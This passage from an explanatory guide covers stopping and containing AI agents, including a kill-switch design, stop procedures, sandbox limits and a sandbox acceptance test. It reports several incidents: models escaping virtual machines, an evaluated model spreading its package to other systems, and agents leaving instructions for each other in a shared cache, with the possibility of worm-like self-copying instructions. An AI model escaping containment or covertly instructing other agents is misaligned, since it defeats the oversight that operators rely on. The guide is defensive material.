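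The 35 seconds begin only when the instruction to stop reaches Control Room. In the September incident, the alert would still have taken up to 15 minutes to reach OpenAI, and staff would then have needed time to decide. The monitor can stop a serious case without waiting for staff to decide, but this makes false alarms more disruptive.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used Control Room or how many false alarms have stopped a job. No independent organisation has published a test of the system either. OpenAI's explanation of the design is credible, but the 35-second limit is the company's own claim.

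### What a stop can't undo

After Control Room stops a job, the research program can keep running without new output from the model, and it may finish the damage. For example, a script that an agent has already started can keep copying files to another server. So the operator also has to kill the processes and close the network connection.

Stopping a run doesn't undo effects that are outside the operator's control. Cutting Mythos 5 off from its evaluation wouldn't have removed its package from the 15 systems that ran it. A thief can keep using a stolen password, and colleagues who have read a false sales report may already have acted on it.

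A company that rents a model from a provider can put a stop control in its harness, because every request to the model passes through there. The sales agent's harness checks a stop record before each request to the model and each tool call. If it can't read the record, it treats the task as stopped. An administrator who stops a task sets off this sequence:

1. The harness sends nothing more to the model, cancels any draft waiting for approval, and tells the tracker server to refuse posts from the task.
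2. The backend kills every process in the container.
3. The harness saves a copy of the scratch folder for the investigation, then deletes the container.
4. The administrator checks the tracker for a post that was already on its way when the task stopped.

If a false or confidential post has appeared, an employee has to remove it and warn the people who read it. The agent's account can't delete posts, so the employee uses her own. If the tracker token may have leaked, the administrator replaces it too.

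### Whether a sandbox is enough

Several security specialists doubt that ordinary sandboxes can contain the most capable agents. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) concludes, "It won't work". He quotes a tester who found that GPT 5.6-Cyber could escape from a virtual machine and concluded that a standard one has too many features that such a model can attack. Even a virtual display adds code that may contain a flaw. OpenAI also found that its agents could escape from several virtual-machine systems, which supports this view.

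These results are stronger evidence about models with advanced hacking skills and time to search for flaws than about an agent that spends a few minutes totaling sales figures. But an attacker could try to use the sales agent's model to search for flaws too, so the company still has to install gVisor updates quickly.

Green, quoted by Willison (2026), explains that OpenAI's agents left instructions for each other in a shared package cache, and that these changed what other agents did. He says personal agents could do the same through email, Slack or shared documents, and that such instructions could spread from agent to agent like a computer worm even if every agent stayed in its own sandbox. Green adds that OpenAI has evidence that models will pass on self-copying instructions, though researchers haven't found such a worm in the wild.

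A stronger virtual machine wouldn't stop this, because the agents would communicate through services they have permission to use. CoSAI, an industry group that works on AI security, makes a related distinction between what an agent can reach and what it may do there. In its example, a gym agent's permissions limited which service it could call but not whose reservations it could act on.

The developers use several kinds of defence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* combines sandboxes with training, monitoring and safeguards that block harmful actions. Anthropic recommends first setting firm limits on the environment, then using reviewer models and training to influence what the agent does within those limits. It also acknowledges that in two of its most instructive incidents, including the Cowork case, data left through permitted routes.

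The disagreement is mostly about how much protection a sandbox and monitoring provide together, since nobody in this dispute claims that a sandbox alone is enough. They provided too little at OpenAI, where the package proxy failed because of software flaws and monitoring failed because nobody acted on what a team had seen. A company therefore has to decide in advance who responds to an alert and give that person the power to stop a run.

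The sales agent has a smaller version of Green's problem. Its post could contain instructions for another agent that reads the tracker. The container can't prevent this, so the analyst has to look for such text when she approves the post, and the company has to limit what the other agent can do.

### An acceptance test for the sales agent

The company uses invented sales data and a test copy of the tracker. It puts a dummy payroll file next to the sales file on the server, because one likely mistake is to mount the whole folder in the container. The harness then runs this script through `run_python`:

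```python
import socket

def attempt(name, action):
    try:
        action()
        print(name, "worked")
    except OSError as error:
        print(name, "failed:", error)

attempt("read sales", lambda: open("/data/sales.csv").read(1))
attempt("read payroll", lambda: open("/data/payroll-test.csv").read(1))
attempt("write scratch", lambda: open("/scratch/test.txt", "w").write("x"))
attempt("change sales", lambda: open("/data/sales.csv", "a"))
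attempt("connect", lambda: socket.create_connection(("192.0.2.10", 443), 3))
```

The address in the last line stands for a test server that the company runs. Reading the sales file and writing to the scratch folder should work, and the other three attempts should fail. The fourth attempt only opens the sales file for writing, so it doesn't alter the data even if the protection is missing. An administrator also runs the last line in a test container with network access to confirm that the server responds.

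The script can't test the parts of the system outside the container, so the company checks those separately.

| Limit | Should work | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Run a script for 5 seconds | Run one for 90 seconds |
| Tracker account | Create a post in Regional Sales | Edit a colleague's post |
| Approval | Send the exact draft the analyst approved | Send it with one figure changed |
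| Customer names | Submit regional totals for approval | Submit a draft that names an invented customer |
| Starting the container | Run a script normally | Run one with the container system switched off |
| Stop control | Finish a task that nobody has stopped | Send a draft or call the model after a stop |

When the container system is switched off, `run_python` must return an error, and the administrator checks that no Python process has started directly on the server.

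The company runs the full test before deployment and after every update. The harness also runs the short script at the start of each task and stops the task if any result is wrong. Finally, an employee who didn't build the agent picks one test post and uses the log to find the script and approval behind it. If she can't, the company adds the missing records before it gives the agent real data.
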